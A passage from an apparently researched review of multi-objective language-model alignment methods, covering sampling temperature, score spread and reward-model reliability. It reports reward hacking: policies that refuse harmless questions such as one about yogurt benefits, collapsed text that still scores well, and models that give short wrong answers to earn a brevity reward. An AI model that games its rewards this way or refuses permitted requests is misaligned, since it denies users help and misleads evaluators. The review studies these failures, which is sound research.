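Lowering the temperature also strengthens the reference model's bias toward its more common responses. Suppose the reference model gives the full answer 80% of the time and a user requests 80% harmlessness. The user gets a refusal 31% of the time at T = 1, 17% at T = 0.5, and almost never as T approaches zero. The responses become more consistent, but their average moves further from the request. Language models apply temperature to tokens instead of whole responses, so real figures will differ, but both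 effects should still appear.

Guided decoding can unintentionally lower the effective temperature. In the safety tests, PARM's reward model starts as a copy of the base model. Before any training, multiplying the two models' probabilities with β = 1 squares the base model's probabilities, which is the same as sampling from it at T = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the setting in UniARM's assistant test, a reward model identical to the base model would have the effect of T = 0.09. Sharper sampling may therefore explain part of any difference between guided and unguided responses. A fair comparison would include the base model at a matching temperature.

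### Which methods have been tested for spread

The main results for these methods don't report how much responses vary under the same requested trade-off. MOD as published always picks the top token, so it has no sampling noise, but its responses can still miss the request in the same way every time. The hypervolume (HV) and mean inner product (MIP) results for MOD, PARM and UniARM are calculated from average scores, so they can't show whether a policy alternates between extremes.

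For MCA, Fu and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 1 and plotted the distributions of helpfulness and harmlessness scores at weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. As the weight on helpfulness increases, the helpfulness scores shift upward and the harmlessness scores shift downward. But the plots pool all the test prompts, so the spread of scores reflects both sampling noise and differences between prompts.

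RMOD's win rate and MATO's score for the worst-served preference are better in one respect, because both average judgments of individual responses, so a policy that alternated between a refusal and a full answer would do badly on either. But neither measures how much responses to the same prompt vary.

Luo and colleagues also tested MATO at four temperatures. The average reward, calculated from the model's own probabilities, fell by about a tenth, from 0.331 at T = 0 to 0.298 at T = 1. They generated three responses per question at each temperature, enough to estimate roughly how much the reward varies between samples, but reported only the averages.

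## Whether the reward models measure what they name

These studies report nearly all their trade-offs as average reward-model scores, usually from the same reward models that guided the training. A policy can raise those scores by improving its responses or by exploiting errors in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. Measuring spread more carefully would not show which of these happened.

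### The scorers behind the results

Lee and colleagues define each objective by the model that scores it.

| Objective | Scorer |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-2-large reward model trained on the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH |
| Helpfulness | GPT-2-large reward model trained on the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH |
| Humor | Classifier that labels text as humorous or not |
| Summary quality | GPT-2 reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries |
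| Faithfulness | BART-based detector of claims that the post doesn't support |

GPT-2-large has about 0.8 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as the policies it scores here. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model that is harder to exploit, notes that reward hacking is worse when the reward model is small or was trained on little data.

He and colleagues trained and tested MOC with GPT-2-large scorers for harmlessness and helpfulness and the same kind of humor classifier. They concede that human evaluation would give stronger evidence, but defend reward models as a proxy because they are trained on people's comparisons of paired responses. That reasoning doesn't apply to the humor classifier, which only sorts text into humorous and not humorous. Xie and colleagues list one set of reward models, which they call oracles, for each task and report no human evaluation.

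All three studies limited responses to 128 tokens, and He and colleagues limited summaries to 48, so the scores also don't reflect problems that would appear later in a longer response.

### Scoring the same responses again

Lee and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the scorers. They rescored each method's existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with two reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and Anthropic-HH. RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

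They attribute RiC's fall to its training, which teaches the model to reproduce responses that got particular scores from particular reward models. This only partly explains the fall, because PPO trains on those scores more directly.

RiC's practice of requesting the highest scores in its data may matter more. The responses with the highest scores tend to be ones whose scores are too high. Suppose half the variance in a score is error. A response that scores three standard deviations above average would then be expected to score only 1.5 above average under a second reward model with independent errors. PPO has the same problem, but its KL penalty limits how far it can move toward such extremes.

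The test is valuable, but Lee and colleagues report its results only as plots and didn't apply it to humor, the objective with the most doubtful scorer. The new reward models may also share some errors with the old ones, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it.

### Refusing to discuss yogurt

The second scoring also exposed an error in the original harmlessness scorer. On Anthropic-HH, when harmlessness has most of the weight, the policies refuse harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original scorer rewards these refusals, which the new one penalizes. Under the new scorers, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front gets worse on both objectives.

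The scorer's training data probably explains the error. In the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH, people tried to provoke harmful responses. Refusing is usually right in such conversations, so the scorer had few examples from which to learn when refusing is wrong.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, counts refusing harmless or ambiguous requests as a form of reward hacking, along with using a fixed template that scores well whatever the input. In several of its experiments, responses whose scores had risen in training failed a more reliable check more often than responses overall.

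Lee and colleagues trust the BeaverTails results more because its prompts are genuinely harmful, so refusing them is correct. This makes BeaverTails better for comparing methods but poor for detecting excessive refusal. Some of its prompts are also less clearly harmful than Lee and colleagues suggest. The question about animals to hunt for fun is one of them, and a list of game animals with a reminder about licenses seems a safe answer.

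The error matters for results covered earlier. MOC's main experiments and the comparison of MAESTRO's adversary with fixed distributions both used Anthropic-HH with the same type of harmlessness scorer, so the harmlessness ends of those fronts deserve less trust than the rest.

### Text that breaks down

Reward scores can also hide badly written text. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a separate model for each weighting, first on about 100 responses whose scores are among the best in the data and close to the requested direction, then on a smaller set of newly generated responses. The paper also checks the wording of the outputs, counting a response as collapsed if any phrase of up to four words appears more than three times, or if the whole response has fewer than five words, such as "Sure, here it is:".

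The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B on Anthropic-HH, with harmlessness and helpfulness as objectives. The collapse rates are averages over the weightings tested.

| Method | Collapsed responses | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 7.0% | 0.75 |
| MODPO | 14.0% | 0.51 |
| Rewarded Soups | 31.3% | 0.36 |
| MORLHF | 35.4% | 0.38 |
| RiC | 41.9% | 0.63 |
| MOD | 49.7% | 0.35 |

The collapse rule flagged more than 30% of responses from four of the six methods. RiC had the second-highest hypervolume even though the rule flagged about two in five of its responses. Either the scorers give good scores to broken text, or the rule flags text that is fine, or probably both.

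Taken literally, the rule would flag any paragraph that uses "the" four times. The collapse rates are too low for that, so the code presumably counts only longer phrases. Even so, MAESTRO's most helpful answer to the hunting question contains "you can" three times in four sentences, and a fourth use would make the answer count as collapsed. The rule would also count a correct one-word answer as collapsed.

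Gu and colleagues blame weighted sums. Two responses can have the same w·r but very different trade-offs, and they argue that training on both teaches the model conflicting patterns. Their own ablation suggests another cause:

| Model | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the whole dataset | 35.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the 100 responses with the highest weighted sum | 6.7% |
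| Fine-tuned on 100 responses near the requested direction | 6.1% |

Training on 100 responses chosen by weighted sum, instead of on the whole dataset, reduces collapse by 29 percentage points. Choosing the responses by a direction instead of a weighted sum reduces it by less than one more point. A ranking that keeps every response can't affect what the model learns, although Gu and colleagues describe the model trained on the whole dataset as another use of weighted sums.

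A more likely cause is ordinary fine-tuning on a large dataset of uneven quality. MORLHF also starts with supervised fine-tuning, and it collapses at almost the same rate as the fine-tuned model. MOD's higher rate may come from always choosing the most likely token, which tends to produce repetition.

### Low spread from stock answers

These failures affect how to interpret a low spread of scores. A policy that refuses every prompt has a low spread and can also score higher than one that responds sensibly.

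Suppose half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless, and a user puts 80% of the weight on harmlessness. Refusals score 2 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness, while good answers to harmless prompts score 1 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness. A new scorer gives the same scores, except that refusals of harmless prompts get −1 for harmlessness.

| Policy | Weighted score, original scorer | Sum of variances, original scorer | Weighted score, new scorer |
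|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only harmful prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Refuses every prompt | 1.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

With the original scorer, the policy that refuses everything does best on both the weighted score and the spread. Sampling several responses to each prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because the refusals would still be identical. Gu and colleagues' rule wouldn't detect it either, since MAESTRO's stock refusal of the hunting question has eight words and no repetition.

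Xie and colleagues interpret low conditional reward dispersion (CRD) as stable control. On their safety task, stock refusals could account for some of the reduction in CRD, though not for the shifts in average scores between weightings. They could check this by reporting CRD for each weighting, the refusal rate on harmless prompts, and the share of nearly identical responses. If CRD fell mainly where harmlessness has most of the weight, and refusals of harmless prompts rose there too, stock refusals would explain part of the apparent stability.

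*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) goes further than most papers by adding GPT-4 comparisons and a benchmark for excessive refusal. But its safety score on that benchmark is the rate at which the model resists genuinely harmful prompts, which a model can maximize by refusing everything.

### Exploiting several rewards at once

Training on several rewards can go wrong even when each reward measures what it should. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. When asked for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21, a model trained only on correctness reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards replied with only "1", in eight tokens.

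Training can favor brevity over correctness because brevity is easier to achieve. Suppose a short guess is never correct and a full solution is never short. The guess always earns one point for brevity, while a full solution that is correct 60% of the time earns 0.6 points on average, so training favors the guess. Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of GRPO, any rule that treats the two rewards alike ends up favoring the easier one, wherever training starts.

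Unequal weights help only if the chance of success times the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on brevity. With weights of (0.8, 0.2) and a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, attempting a solution earns an expected reward of 0.16, while a short guess earns 0.2. This fits the finding that lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse without preventing it.

Refusal may play the same role in multi-objective alignment, because a stock refusal reliably scores well on harmlessness while a helpful answer takes more skill. If the weights specify how much of one objective to give up for a gain in another, a policy that refuses too often may be following them correctly. The problem would then be that the weights don't express what the user wants.

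Li and colleagues' remedy is to give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when trained on the plain sum, and its responses were 44% shorter than those of a model trained only on correctness. This works when one objective clearly comes first, but when users set the weights, they decide which one that is.

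Rescaling the rewards isn't enough. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO tends to ignore rewards that vary little and exploit those that vary a lot. In translation, for example, it optimized for readability and neglected consistency with the original. To fix this, the paper normalizes each reward separately, but Li and colleagues found that this version collapses in the same way as the plain sum.

A second reward can also help. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), an image generator trained only to include the requested objects produced simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. Adding a reward based on human preferences delayed and lessened this problem, though it could still return with enough training.

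In a preference-conditioned policy, this counterbalance is weakest at the ends of the front, where one objective has nearly all the weight. The yogurt refusals appeared near one of these ends. When the reference point is distant, hypervolume depends mostly on the scores at the ends, which are the least trustworthy.

### What people have judged

Human evaluation could settle some of these doubts, but Lee, He, Xie and their colleagues didn't ask people whether responses matched the requested weights. The 12-person study of UC-MOA covered only five prompts, too few to test a range of weightings.

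*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) uses a language model to judge which of two responses better fits the requested weights on helpfulness and verbosity. The order of the responses is randomized, and factually wrong or unsafe responses lose regardless of verbosity. This tests the match between response and weights more directly than a reward score does, but the better of the two responses may still be far from what the weights call for. The result also depends on how the judge interprets a given weight on verbosity.

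He and colleagues compared some of MOC's and RiC's answers by reading them. When a user asked which fruits are good for someone with low potassium, RiC advised consulting a doctor, and MOC listed bananas, berries, apples, oranges and grapes. He and colleagues judged MOC's answer better because it gave the requested list. But berries, apples and grapes contain relatively little potassium, so three of the five fruits are poor advice. Another user asked MOC which superpower it would not want. With all the weight on harmlessness, MOC named one, but it listed common superpowers and said goodbye when all the weight was on helpfulness.

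Human judges could test whether responses reflect the requested weights without using a reward model. They would see two responses to the same prompt, generated under different weights, and pick the one generated with more weight on harmlessness. Guessing would be right half the time, and 400 independent comparisons would give the measured accuracy a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Including harmless prompts would also show how often the policy makes the responses differ by refusing.

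### When shared scorers rank methods fairly

One reply to these concerns is that all the methods in a comparison train on the same scorers, so the scorers' errors shouldn't favor any of them. Lee and colleagues make this argument about the harmlessness scorer, saying that its error affects every method equally.

Reward-model scores can still rank methods correctly if the methods gain similar amounts from the reward model's errors. Suppose one method's responses have a true quality of 1.0 and gain 0.2 from the errors, while another's have a true quality of 0.8 and gain 0.6. The second method scores 1.4 and the first scores 1.2, even though the second method's responses are worse. Methods that train in different ways, or move different distances from the reference model, are more likely to differ in how much they gain from the errors.

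MAESTRO's lead over Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups is therefore fairly credible, because all three use PPO with the same settings and MAESTRO stayed ahead under the new scorers. The comparison of MI-EPO with MO-ODPO is similarly well controlled, since the two differ by a single loss term, but Xie and colleagues didn't repeat it with other scorers. Comparisons with RiC are the least reliable, because RiC trains by imitation and its results worsened the most when the scorers changed. If RiC's scores were also inflated in the MOC experiments, MOC's true lead over RiC could be larger than He and colleagues reported.
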